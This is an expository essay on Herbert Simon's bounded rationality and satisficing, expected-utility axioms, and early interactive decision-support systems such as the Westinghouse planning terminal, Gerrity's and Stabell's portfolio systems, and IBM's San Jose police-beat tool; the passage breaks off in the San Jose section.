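# Bounded rationality in administrative decisions and the design of decision-support systems

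## Rational choice, bounded rationality and a playground budget in Milwaukee

Bounded rationality is goal-directed choice by someone with incomplete knowledge, limited ability to calculate and limited time. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American scholar of public administration, economics and later artificial intelligence, developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to describe how administrators decide. He won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for research on decision-making in organizations. The idea matters to designers of decision-support systems, which are interactive computer systems that help a person make a decision without making it for them. These designers need a view of how people decide without such a system, and some view of what would count as deciding better.

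Simon's starting point was a budget dispute. In 1934–35 he studied Milwaukee's public recreational facilities, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the recreation programme's aims and did not appear to be competing for territory. Yet, as Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), they argued continually over how to divide money between physical maintenance and supervising children's play.

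In economics textbooks, the way to settle this sort of quarrel was to move money from maintenance to supervision as long as a dollar bought more of what the city wanted there, and to stop when the last dollar bought the same amount on either side. The officials did not do this, and Simon concluded that they couldn't. The calculation needs a production function, a measured relation between what an agency spends and what it gets, and nobody had one for playgrounds. Each official had only a rough notion of what playground money achieved, and the two notions were incompatible. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

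This is a single case, recounted four decades later by Simon, whose theory it launched, and a visitor might not have been able to tell it from an ordinary turf war. But even two perfectly selfless officials would have lacked the production function they needed to calculate how to divide the budget.

### What a rational choice would have required

The textbook answer assumes that the decision-maker knows every available option, knows or can compute the consequences of each, and can compare all those consequences, however different, on a single measure of value that will not change later. In Milwaukee, he would have needed a list of every feasible split of the budget, a forecast of how each would affect the lawns and the children, and a fixed rate for trading shade against supervised play.

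Few forecasts are certain, so the standard normative theory (an account of how an ideally rational agent would decide) works with averages. The expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(*a*) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

where the o's are the possible outcomes of the option, the p's are their probabilities, which add up to 1, and u is a number for how much the agent values each outcome. The agent takes the option with the highest total.

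The u's come from preferences between gambles. Suppose an official's best outcome is a supervisor at every playground, the worst is locked gates, and well-kept grounds without supervisors lie somewhere between. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. We then offer the official a gamble between those two and adjust the odds until he is indifferent between taking the gamble and getting the unsupervised grounds for certain. If that happens when the gamble has a 3/4 chance of the best outcome, unsupervised grounds have a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so two officials' utilities do not share a scale.

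John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists these as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent can judge one better or both equally good; "I can't say" is not allowed. This requirement is more demanding than it looks. The encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people living to sixty, and administrators must make similar comparisons every year when they set public budgets.

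Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of it is the "money pump" argument. Someone who would swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will also pay a little to swap C back for A. That person then has A again, but has lost the payment and would make the same trades again.

Continuity requires that if A is the worst outcome, C is the best and B lies between them, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its probability. Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a tiny risk of death, even though they say they would never stake their lives on a gain of ten dollars.

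Independence is the one that people most famously break. It means that when two gambles share a component, the shared part should make no difference to which gamble the agent prefers. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's test from the early 1950s, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Then the experimenter replaces the $2,400 on those 66 tickets with nothing, in both options. What remains is a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people now switch to the larger prize. The change was identical on both sides, so by independence nobody should switch. (Prospect theory, a later descriptive account of choice under risk, gives up this axiom.)

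Allais's example is an objection to expected utility as a description of human beings, but Simon's objection is different. The people choosing among Allais's tickets had every option, prize and probability printed in front of them, while the Milwaukee officials had none of that. Simon's objection is that before the axioms can apply, somebody has to find the options, guess at the consequences and decide what to count as success. Most models of bounded rationality therefore describe a process and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes, do not amount to deleting one axiom from the list.

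### Search, aspiration levels and satisficing

Simon set out such a process in a 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. (The paper doesn't use the phrase "bounded rationality"; McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* dates it to a 1957 book.) His main simplification was to replace the fine-grained utility scale with two values, V(s) = 1 if an outcome s is satisfactory and V(s) = 0 if it isn't. The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level, a notion Simon took from psychologists' experiments.

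Roughly, the decision-maker first picks a set of outcomes that would all be satisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. The search covers only the options that have come to mind, usually a small part of those that exist. The decision-maker examines these one at a time and takes the first that passes. Information about any other option can stay vague, because the choice doesn't depend on it. Simon called this procedure satisficing.

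Settling for a good option can greatly shorten a search. Simon tried this by hand on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that looking eight moves ahead for each player gave about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

If no option meets the aspiration level, either the level falls or the decision-maker searches for options not yet considered. Simon thought that individuals differ in which of these they do more. When good options turn up easily, the level rises until it rules some of them out. These adjustments make it likely that the decision-maker ends up with a sensible standard.

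One objection to a yes-or-no scale is that it ignores differences people care about. A house seller who would be satisfied with anything above $15,000 would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that sellers seldom have both offers at once. They must accept or refuse one before they learn whether a better one is coming. For that kind of decision, the seller needs a cut-off, and the remaining question is where to set it.

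The 1955 paper also contains an extension that fits the Milwaukee quarrel better than the basic model does. When several values are at stake and nobody can convert one into another, each has its own aspiration level, and an option is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every value i. The values can also represent the wishes of different people. Suppose the public works head would accept any budget that keeps the grounds safe and the grass short, and the recreation head any budget that puts a supervisor at each playground after school. A split that meets both standards ends the argument without anyone having to decide how much mowing an hour of supervision is worth. If no split does, one official has to lower a standard, or somebody has to think of a new option, such as using volunteers.

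### Leasing an office

The appendix to the same paper derives the best possible rule for a house seller, and the same reasoning can be used to work out how much satisficing costs an agency that needs an office. In this invented example, the agency must sign a one-year lease within five weeks. It receives one offer a week, must answer before it sees the next, and cannot go back to an office it has refused. Inspecting an office costs $2,000 in staff time. Each office's rent is equally likely to be $100,000, $110,000, $120,000, $130,000 or $140,000, and the offices are otherwise alike. If the agency refuses the first four offers, it must take the fifth.

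An optimiser who knows all this works backward from the last week. Going on to the fifth offer costs an average of $122,000, which is $2,000 for the inspection plus an average rent of $120,000. In week four, the optimiser therefore accepts any rent up to $120,000. The expected cost of going on to week four is then $116,800, so in week three the optimiser accepts only $110,000 or less. The same calculation gives the same cut-off for weeks one and two.

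A satisficer does none of this and takes the first offer that is good enough. Suppose the agency paid about $120,000 for its last office and will accept any offer at or below that price. If the first three offers are $120,000, $130,000 and $110,000, the satisficer signs in the first week and spends $122,000 in all, while the optimiser waits for the third offer and spends $116,000. The optimiser can also spend more than the satisficer. With offers of $120,000, $140,000, $130,000, $130,000 and $140,000, it refuses the first four and spends $150,000. The rules compare as follows when averaged over all possible sequences.

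| Rule | Offers inspected | Search cost | Rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 1.00 | $2,000 | $120,000 | $122,000 |
| Satisfice at $120,000 throughout | 1.65 | $3,299 | $110,256 | $113,555 |
| Satisfice at $110,000, then at $120,000 after two refusals | 2.16 | $4,323 | $107,376 | $111,699 |
| Optimise | 2.26 | $4,525 | $106,944 | $111,469 |

The fixed satisficer searches less, pays more rent and ends up about $2,090 worse off than the optimiser, which is under 2% of the total. But the optimiser starts out knowing the full distribution of rents, and the table leaves out the cost of getting that information. If a market survey costs more than $2,090, the satisficer does better. The third rule gets within $230 of the optimum without using probabilities, by starting with an ambitious target and then relaxing it.

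The third rule does well partly because its starting point suits this market. An agency that holds out for $100,000 until the last week averages $114,915, which is worse than it would do by settling for $120,000 from the start. Satisficing works only as well as its aspiration levels, and these come from experience, which may have been gained in a different market.

Economists noticed that they could include the cost of searching in the optimiser's problem. George Stigler did this in 1961 for buyers of used cars, who should search until another look costs as much as it is likely to save. Simon had already shown the same equivalence in 1956, and he allowed that aspiration levels might, in the long run, settle where an optimiser would have set them. He didn't think this saved the classical theory. To balance the cost of search against its return, the agency must already know what further search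 would probably turn up. It doesn't know this, and without some idea of what the market survey would contain, it can't tell whether the survey is worth buying.

### Facts, values and subgoals

The lease is an easy case because everything in it is measured in dollars. Most administrative decisions are harder, and Simon (1997) offers a vocabulary for them in *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947 and later reissued with his commentaries. In Simon's account, a decision rests on factual premises, about how the world is and what will follow from an action, and value premises, about what is worth having. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes the book's example of a park foreman who chooses among jobs such as cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs, while the values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness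 for recreation that legislation and society have already settled.

Real problems seldom separate values from facts so neatly. A police department may treat catching criminals as an end in itself or as a means of protecting citizens, so the objective mixes a value with a factual claim. Administrators also cannot avoid weighing values by declining to discuss them. In another of Simon's examples, a recreation department wants to improve children's health, give them something good to do and prevent delinquency. If its programme consists largely of athletics for adolescent boys, the department has given preventing delinquency a heavy weight, whether or not anyone there decided to.

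In these terms, the Milwaukee officials lacked both factual and value premises. Someone could have established some of the facts by counting how many more children came to a playground when it had a supervisor, but counting could not have settled how much a child's supervised afternoon is worth compared with a pleasant view for the neighbours.

People in this position judge their options against a nearer goal that they can connect to actions, such as the state of the grass or the number of supervised hours. Simon called this subgoal identification. Which subgoal people adopt depends on what they know, where they have worked and what their part of the organization focuses on. Simon added that self-interest and the desire for power can also shape the choice.

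This has a use, because an official who had to judge every decision against the whole range of human values would never finish one. A fire chief can do the job, and a council can hold the chief to account, because the job is limited to fires. If the chief were free to decide that parks mattered more than fire engines and rebuild the department accordingly, the council would have no specific duty to hold the chief to. Problems arise when someone has to weigh a subgoal against values outside it. Simon thought that loyalty to a department left almost any department head unable to balance its financial needs against those of other departments, and he gave this as the reason for having a central budget office.

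The Milwaukee case does not show whether people saw the problem differently or just wanted different things. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, ran a better test in 1958 with executives who had read a case from a business-policy casebook. The executives had no department to defend in the company they read about, so differences in diagnosis more likely came from perception than from self-interest. Sales executives mostly identified a sales problem, and manufacturing executives a problem of internal organization. The accounting executives also named sales, so people did not simply name their own department. In Simon's summary, business experience mostly determined what the executives saw.

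Later work has narrowed this a good deal. In a field study, *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that top executives' functional experience had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments. In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated both the casebook study and a later study by Walsh that had reached different conclusions. They traced the disagreement to differences in experimental procedure, as managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Selective perception therefore seems to be real in some settings but fairly weak, and part of the original effect may have come from how the experimenters worded the question. This is good news for designers of decision-support tools,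 who can change the wording of a question much more easily than a manager's professional background.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Many economists thought that none of this was their concern. Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of that view in a 1953 essay. In the passages that Simon quotes and discusses, Friedman argues that no theory is completely realistic, so pointing out unrealistic assumptions proves nothing by itself. He judges a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand, or better than those of its rivals. For many purposes, physicists can rightly use the law of falling bodies without accounting for air resistance. Similarly, an economist who wants to know how a tax will affect the price of steel can assume that steel firms maximise profit without checking the firms directly.

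Simon used part of his Nobel lecture to reply to Friedman. He pointed out that the simple law of falling bodies works where air resistance hardly matters, and ignoring it there is not unrealistic. The example therefore counts against Friedman, since one has to know when the assumption is nearly true to know when to use the law. Simon also denied that economists must wait for prices and quantities to judge a theory of choice. The classical theory makes definite predictions about what individual decision-makers do, and researchers can watch them, second by second if they want to. He also teased his opponents for demanding that businessmen maximise while settling for theories that were good enough.

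The argument about evidence from markets seems to me the strongest. Demand curves generally slope downward, as they would if consumers maximised utility. But in 1962 the economist Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the classical theory, showed that they would also slope downward under many other decision rules, even thoroughly irrational ones, because a price rise reduces what people can afford however they choose. The slope therefore doesn't confirm that consumers maximise utility. Becker's result also partly supports Friedman, because the false assumption does no harm if an economist needs only the slope. Simon named cases where he thought the assumption did do harm. For example, classical theory needs firms' long-run cost curves to be U-shaped, but in many industries costs at large scale stay flat or keep falling. He admitted that a conclusive case would need a much longer review, and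 that a modified classical theory might cope with stable economies not too far from competitive equilibrium.

Designers of decision aids can leave that dispute open and apply Friedman's own test. Their purpose is to help a particular official with a particular budget, so the predictions that matter are about which options the official will consider, what they will overlook and when they will stop searching. A theory that assumes the official knows every option and computes every consequence makes no useful prediction about any of these, and it implies that the official needs no help.

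### From description to advice

An accurate description of how people decide doesn't tell them how they should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality separates three kinds of theory, using arithmetic as an example. A normative theory sets the standard, which for arithmetic is a set of axioms. A descriptive theory explains how people actually add, including their mistakes. A prescriptive theory recommends what to do, given the standard and people's abilities. A school curriculum is prescriptive in this sense, since it doesn't teach children to add by giving them the axioms.

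The office lease illustrates all three. Calculating backward from the fifth week gives the normative standard. "Officials sign for the first office that costs no more than the last one" is a descriptive claim, which could be false. "Start at $110,000 and give way after two refusals" is prescriptive advice. It requires only what an official can do, and one can judge it by how close it comes to the standard.

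Simon saw two ways of producing advice that real organizations could compute. One can simplify the world until its optimum can be computed, or keep more of its detail and accept a satisfactory answer. He and three colleagues took the first approach in work published in 1960, looking for a rule that would tell a factory how far to smooth production and employment and how much stock to hold against uncertain orders. The exact problem was too hard to solve in practice, so they assumed that all the relevant costs were quadratic. This gave them a simple linear rule that needed only the *expected* level of future sales. The rule is optimal for a factory with quadratic costs but at best good enough for a real one. Simon did not think that either approach was better in general.

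Both approaches concentrate on the moment of choosing, when much of the decision process is already over. *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960) divides the process into three phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice is selecting one of them. The sales and manufacturing executives already differed in the intelligence phase, before anyone proposed a remedy. The agency looking for an office spends its money on finding and inspecting offices, and it chooses quickly once it has an aspiration level. A decision-support system can help in any of the phases, and designers later classified decisions by how much of each one a fixed procedure could handle.

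In his 1997 commentary on *Administrative Behavior*, Simon judged the early generations of management information systems and decision aids to have been "something less than a great success". Their builders had assumed that managers lacked information. Simon thought managers had plenty of information but too little time to attend to it, so a system that mainly delivered more would add to their load. He wanted systems that helped people find the little that was relevant to the task in front of them.

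## Early interactive systems for production planners and portfolio managers

Simon thought that managers lacked time and attention rather than information. Gorry and Morton (1971), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a similar conclusion in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. (Michael Scott Morton's surname appears as both Morton and Scott Morton.) They noted that companies had been buying computers for fifteen years, but that very few of the resulting systems had much effect on how managers made decisions. System builders tended to blame poor decisions on poor information, so they supplied more current, more accurate or more detailed figures. Gorry and Morton thought that most managers would gain more from better ways of working with the information they already had.

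### Which parts of a decision a procedure can handle

Their framework sorts decisions by purpose and by structure. They took three categories of purpose from Robert Anthony's 1965 book on planning and control. Strategic planning means deciding on an organization's objectives, resources and policies. Management control means making sure people use the resources effectively and efficiently to meet those objectives, and operational control means making sure specific tasks get done.

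These activities need different information. A strategic planner needs information only occasionally and can often work with rough totals, many of them from outside the organization. A warehouse manager needs detailed, accurate internal figures all the time. Gorry and Morton therefore opposed the "total systems approach", whose supporters wanted to link all of a company's systems and build them on its detailed operating data. A company that wants a five-year sales forecast rarely needs to add up every accounting record, because a sample or an estimate will usually do.

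The other half of the framework comes from Simon, who distinguished "programmed" decisions, which are routine and have a definite procedure, from "nonprogrammed" ones, which are new, elusive or important enough to need individual treatment. Gorry and Morton renamed these structured and unstructured, because the original words suggested that the difference had to do with computers. They applied the distinction to each of Simon's phases of intelligence, design and choice. A decision is fully structured if someone can write down a rule for every phase, and semi-structured if one or two phases have no such rule.

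Their example of a fully structured decision is reordering a stocked part when demand, delivery times and costs are all known fairly accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory uses 100 hinges a week and waits two weeks for a delivery. Placing an order costs $40, and keeping one hinge in stock for a year costs $2.60. The factory should reorder when its stock falls to 200 hinges, which will last until the delivery arrives. The standard formula for the cheapest order size is

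Q = √(2DK/h) = √(2 × 5,200 × 40 / 2.60) = 400

where D is yearly demand, K is the cost of placing an order and h is the yearly cost of holding one unit. With orders of 400, the factory spends $520 a year on placing orders and another $520 on storage. Smaller orders would raise the first cost by more than they cut the second, and larger orders would do the reverse.

The 200-hinge threshold covers the intelligence phase, since it shows when there is a decision to make. The formula covers the design phase, and the choice is automatic because there is only one answer. If a competitor is about to launch a cheaper product, the formula still works, but someone has to notice the threat and guess how it will affect D. The decision is now semi-structured because the intelligence phase needs judgment. For a case like this, Gorry and Morton suggested that the manager and the computer search for problems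 together and that the computer do the rest. If all three phases are unstructured, a designer can only provide data and useful ways of displaying it.

Gorry and Morton combined the two classifications into a grid and filled it with examples such as these. They drew a line between largely structured and largely unstructured decisions, placed semi-structured decisions around it, and warned that all the boundaries were fuzzy.

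| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely structured | Order entry, reordering stock | Short-term forecasting, analysing deviations from predictable costs | Mix of tankers in an oil fleet, factory location |
| Largely unstructured | Job-shop scheduling, controlling a project's costs | Preparing budgets, planning sales and production | Mergers, new products |

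Almost all the existing systems were in the top left cell, while the decisions that mattered most to senior managers were in the bottom row. Gorry and Morton thought interactive terminals had the most potential for semi-structured decisions, in the middle of the grid. A manager could use a terminal to ask a distant computer a question and get an answer within seconds, instead of submitting a job and waiting for a printout. If a rule covers the whole decision, nobody needs to step in while the computer works, and if no rule covers any of it, the computer has little to calculate. When rules cover only part of a decision, the manager's next question often depends on the last answer, so a fast reply is useful.

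Scott Morton (1979) later used chess to explain this in *Decision Support Systems*. A system that supports a player could look up famous openings in a database and calculate the best move once only two or three pieces remain. In the middle game, it could use rules of thumb to suggest several moves or point out problems with a move the player has in mind. The player still decides, but the kind of help depends on how much of the problem people know how to solve.

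Decisions can also move from unstructured to structured. Gorry and Morton pointed out that well-paid middle managers had once decided when to reorder stock, and that their skill had made a big difference to profits. By 1971, a formula did better on average than most people for standard items. Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, report Moore and Chang's objection to the whole scheme, which is that a problem is structured or unstructured only relative to a particular decision-maker. The stock example supports this objection, because reordering hinges is structured for a clerk who has the formula but not for one who has never heard of it. A designer therefore has to find out how the people concerned make a decision, rather than choose a system by looking the decision up in the grid.

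Gorry and Morton also recommended that the analyst build a descriptive model of the decision process before designing anything, and get it mainly from the managers, who usually worked from models they had never put into words. They did not think this ruled out normative advice, since people can criticise a decision process more easily once it is written down.

### Planning laundry equipment at Westinghouse

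Scott Morton had already worked on a system of this kind. The Westinghouse Electric Corporation had about 70 divisions, which made everything from large turbines to electric toothbrushes. Its Laundry Equipment Division regularly had to set sales and production plans for the coming months. Scott Morton and Stephens (1968), in *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process*, described the task and the system that Westinghouse managers used for it. (Stephens worked for Westinghouse.)

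The managers had to balance expected demand, merchandising plans, existing stock and factory capacity, first for each model and its colours and then for the whole division. Plans that looked right for each model could add up to more machines than the factory could make, and to cut the total, the managers had to revise the plans for individual models. The marketing manager knew about promotions and competitors, while the production manager knew about the factory and its workforce. The two therefore had different subgoals, much as the Milwaukee officials did, though here both managers could express their plans in numbers of machines.

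Under the old process, the managers did most of the work by hand. Scott Morton (1970), in *Program Management and Interactive Management Decision Systems*, reported that three managers spent five full days in meetings on it. (This account does not name the division, but it cites the same research and evidently concerns the same project.) The main bottleneck was calculation. The managers had so much data to work through by hand that they could not easily add new kinds of analysis or change how they planned. They also spent a good deal of time debating the likely effects of a proposed plan, and a staff member analysed the data and mediated between marketing and production.

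In his book *Management Decision Systems* (1971), Scott Morton analyzed the old process in nine cells, dividing each of Simon's three phases into generation, manipulation and selection. In the design phase, for example, these might be thinking of a production plan, working out its effect on stock and deciding whether it deserves more attention. He later used the same cells to describe the effects of the new system, which made the comparison more specific than asking generally whether the managers found the computer useful.

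Westinghouse received the terminal in the spring of 1966. It had a keyboard, a light-pen and a screen that could draw graphs. A manager could point the light-pen at items on the screen to call up data or request a calculation. A telephone line linked the terminal to the company's central computers. The managers could see past sales, earlier production schedules, current stock and a computer-generated sales forecast, and they could change the planned figures and see the consequences. Answers took between one and ten seconds. The data were at least a week old, which was recent enough for planning months ahead.

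According to Scott Morton and Stephens, the system affected all three of Simon's phases. During intelligence, the managers browsed through the data and looked more closely at anything odd, and so found more problems. During design, graphs made trends and deviations easier to see. During choice, the managers could suggest a plan, look at its results and try another. Scott Morton and Stephens report that the managers "tried many more solutions" than before, but give no count.

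The change in time is easier to measure. After six months of using the system, the three managers needed about half a day of meetings instead of five days. Scott Morton says they had exactly the same data as under the old process, so more information can't explain the saving. This fits Gorry and Morton's view that managers mostly needed help processing the information they had.

The light-pen at Westinghouse made plans faster to inspect, and the office lease in the previous section shows why this should also lead people to examine more options. If inspecting an office cost $500 instead of $2,000, the optimiser would turn down a rent of $110,000 in the first week and hold out for $100,000. The average number of offices inspected would rise from 2.26 to 2.68. A satisficer's rising aspiration level would have a similar effect.

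The screen also changed the managers' discussions. Scott Morton gives a hypothetical example in which a sales manager promises to sell 100,000 units in the last quarter, more than the factory can make without overtime. The production manager calls up sales for the same quarter in the previous three years, and none exceeds 75,000 units. The sales manager may still insist, and may be right, but everyone now knows how far the promise exceeds past sales and who made it.

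The system took longer to affect the managers' own rules of thumb. Once they had some free time and the system had revealed inconsistencies, they began to worry about the quality of their decision process and to suggest changes to the system. The researchers could record the screens and the conversation, then replay a session to look for unstated rules the managers were using. They could test a suspected rule on earlier sessions and ask the managers whether it was right. After another year of use, the managers were beginning to question the overall model behind their decisions.

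This evidence is encouraging, but it does not show whether the plans improved. The two papers contain no figures on unsold machines, lost sales or production costs, and shorter meetings could in principle produce worse plans. The evaluation had no comparison group, and the evaluators were close to the project. Scott Morton called specific findings tentative and said that the effects of such systems were hard to measure. He knew of at least two successful installations and several less successful ones. In the less successful cases that he examined, users learned something, but the system did not affect their decision process as intended.

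He thought such failures often came from a poor choice of problem. Some experimenters had given managers a screen full of information that they did not need or could have got from an ordinary printout, and then concluded that interactive displays did not suit managers. Scott Morton and Stephens recommended terminals for problems that, like production planning at Westinghouse, involved a large body of data, a lot of calculation, a need for judgment and several measures of success.

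### A portfolio system meant to change its users

The Westinghouse managers started with their existing task and data, and nobody required them to adopt a particular way of deciding. Thomas Gerrity had a more ambitious aim in the design method he published in 1970 and 1971. He applied it to managers in bank trust departments, who invest clients' money.

Stabell (1975), in *Design and Implementation of Decision Support Systems*, explains the logic of the method. The designer models how the managers currently decide and how they should decide according to a normative theory. The difference between the two models defines the change that the system should bring about. The finished system supports the current process at first so that managers will use it, and Gerrity expected their behaviour to evolve toward the normative model.

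Finance theory offers a simple illustration of such a gap. A manager who works stock by stock asks whether each share is a good buy. Since Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s, the normative theory has instead judged a share by what it does to the return and risk of the whole portfolio. Suppose that two shares have the same expected return, and that each one's yearly return has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it swings around its average) of 20%. If a client's money is split equally between them, the standard deviation of the portfolio is

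20% × √((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two returns. If the shares nearly always rise and fall together, with ρ = 0.9, the portfolio's standard deviation is 19.5%, and holding both has reduced the risk very little. If their returns are uncorrelated, it drops to 14.1%. A manager who studies each share separately will miss this difference, because it belongs to the pair.

A designer who wanted managers to think about whole portfolios could begin with a screen that lists a client's holdings, which they already consult, and put a display of the portfolio's overall risk one step away. Managers who opened the list might then start using the risk display, and Gerrity's method depends on their doing so.

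Stabell tested this in practice for his MIT doctoral thesis, *Individual differences in managerial decision making processes* (1974), by studying how managers used an interactive portfolio system that came out of Gerrity's method. He treated their use of the system as evidence about how they made decisions, and did not assume that they all worked as the designer had planned. Scott Morton was his adviser, so the criticism that followed came from within the group that had promoted such systems.

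In the 1975 paper, Stabell concluded from this experience that Gerrity's method made it difficult to bring about the desired change. Having a working system that could support the new process was not enough to make the managers adopt it.

### Why the change did not come

Stabell gave three connected reasons. The first was that managers had little capacity for change, and the method neither accounted for this nor did anything about it. This is a problem for any design that relies on gradual evolution. Busy people who already have a way of working that succeeds will probably use a new system to do the same work faster, which gives them less reason to change how they work.

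He also argued that the desired way of deciding was never made operational, meaning that nobody had translated it into steps a manager could take. "Consider the portfolio as a whole" is a reasonable principle, but a manager can't tell from it which client to start with, which display to open or when to stop. Nor can a manager do the full calculation unaided, since a portfolio of 50 shares has 1,225 pairs, each with a correlation to estimate. A computer can do the arithmetic, but the manager must still decide whether to trust the estimates and what to sell. Stabell traced the lack of operational detail to how the method modelled decisions. It described how managers decided and how they should decide, but included too little about the behaviour that would take them from one to the other.

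Stabell's remaining criticism was that the designer controlled the development, diagnosing the managers' faults, setting the goal and building the system to achieve it. Stabell thought this made the managers' low capacity for change a bigger problem and turned development into an attempt to manipulate them. If managers don't know that a system is meant to change how they decide, they can't say that the goal is wrong or that their bank's rules hinder the change, and they have no reason to practise the new behaviour when the old one is easier.

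Whether Stabell's list is complete depends partly on one's theory of how managers decide. Keen and Scott Morton, in *Decision Support Systems* (1978), set out five views of decision-making, and each suggests a different reason why a portfolio manager might go on working stock by stock:

- **Rational.** A manager who falls short of the best choice must be missing information or computing power, so a good enough system should fix the problem.
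- **Satisficing.** If working stock by stock keeps clients content, the manager has no reason to look for another method.
- **Organizational process.** Decisions largely follow from an organization's standard procedures. If a bank's analysts send out recommendations on one share at a time, its managers will tend to respond to one share at a time.
- **Political.** Decisions come out of bargaining between people with different interests. A manager may avoid stating a goal for each portfolio because superiors could later use it as a measure of failure.
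- **Individual differences.** People approach the same problem in different ways, so one manager may take to the risk display while a colleague at the next desk ignores it.

The low capacity for change that Stabell describes could have several causes, which call for different remedies. Training might help a manager who doesn't understand correlation, but it would do little for one whose bank organizes its work around individual shares. That bank may have to change its procedures before the system can have much effect.

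### Designing with the manager

Stabell's best-known recommendation was to design a system with the manager instead of for the manager. He proposed giving managers a larger part in development because their capacity for change is limited and designers had too much control. He also proposed a different way of modelling decisions, in which the designer and the manager would be guided by the behavioural differences between bounded and unbounded rationality.

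That second proposal could make the goal much more concrete. A manager can make changes that fall between satisficing and comparing every option, such as examining three possible trades before choosing one, or writing down a client's objectives before looking at any shares. A designer can build a display for each step, and both can check later whether the manager is following it.

The Westinghouse project gives the recommendation some support. The managers suggested changes and soon took an active part in developing the system through a series of small revisions. They planned faster and started to question their own rules. But they took on this role after the first version had already saved them time, so the system's success may partly explain their participation. They also weren't working toward a prescribed process. The case shows that managers can change a good deal while helping to shape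 a system, but not that they would have moved toward a normative model that someone else had chosen.

Gorry and Morton had already said in 1971 that the analyst and the manager should develop a model together. Stabell identified what goes wrong when the manager only supplies information for the model and the designer decides its purpose. He reasoned from experience with one system and did not compare his proposal with Gerrity's approach in a trial. Working with managers also carries a risk, as his own diagnosis suggests, because those with little capacity for change may ask for a faster version of what they already do.

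*An Investment Decision Making System* describes a system for managing pension funds that had been running for more than three years at a large institutional investor and had significantly changed the jobs of both security analysts and portfolio managers. Its developers had analysed what changes the institution needed in its information flows and responsibilities, so the managers did not have to change their habits while everything around them stayed the same. The institution credited the system with bringing in new business. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of investment results, but it suggests that portfolio managers can change their habits when their employer changes their work along with the software.

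Stabell kept trying to change how managers decide. In a 1983 paper quoted in *Decision Support Systems Wisdom*, he based a system's design mainly on diagnosis and the specification of changes. Diagnosis meant finding out how people currently decide, how they should decide and why they don't already do so. Gerrity's method had covered the first two questions. By asking the third, a designer might discover the analysts' one-share recommendations or a manager's fear of written goals. Specifying changes then meant choosing which improvements to pursue. Gachet and Sprague (2008), in *Context in Decision Support Systems Development*, describe the approach as a reaction against methods that concentrated on the technology, and they classify it as normative because it aims to change the existing process.

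A system that fits existing habits can therefore change them, though fitting them is not enough. The managers at Westinghouse already wanted to compare plans but had been held back by the work of calculating them, so faster calculation removed the obstacle. The portfolio managers had a system that supported both their old process and the prescribed one. If a screen makes it quicker both to check a single share and to examine a whole portfolio, a manager who was content to check single shares can check more of them.

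## Police officers redrawing patrol beats in San Jose

Police officers who divide a city into patrol beats, the areas that individual patrol cars normally cover, have no theory that defines a better decision, as finance theory did for designers who worked with portfolio managers. Equal workloads are fair to the officers and leave each car some time to patrol, but the most equal plan may split a neighbourhood between two cars or leave an officer with a long drive from one half of a beat to the other. A new boundary also takes officers away from streets they know. People can agree that all these things matter and still disagree about how many extra minutes of driving to accept in order to keep an officer who knows the local shopkeepers.

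The number of possible plans is also enormous. In the early 1970s, San Jose, California, had 34 beats, and its police planned new ones by grouping 273 small zones. There are more than 10³⁸⁹ ways to sort 273 zones into 40 groups. Most are absurd because they scatter a beat across the whole city, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to list.

IBM's research laboratory in San Jose built the Geo-data Analysis and Display System (GADS) for problems of this kind. Mantey writes in *The Design and Evaluation of An Interactive Geo-Data Analysis and Display System* that the aim was to let nonprogrammers use their job experience to define and solve problems.

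### From call records to a map

The first difficulty was getting the data onto one map. In *Geographic Base Files*, Mantey and Carlson describe a city that counts burglaries by police beat and household incomes by census tract. If the two sets of areas share few boundaries, nobody can relate burglary to income for any small area. But if the police record the street address of each call, a computer can locate the calls using a geographic base file, which links addresses to map coordinates, and then count them for any areas the user draws.

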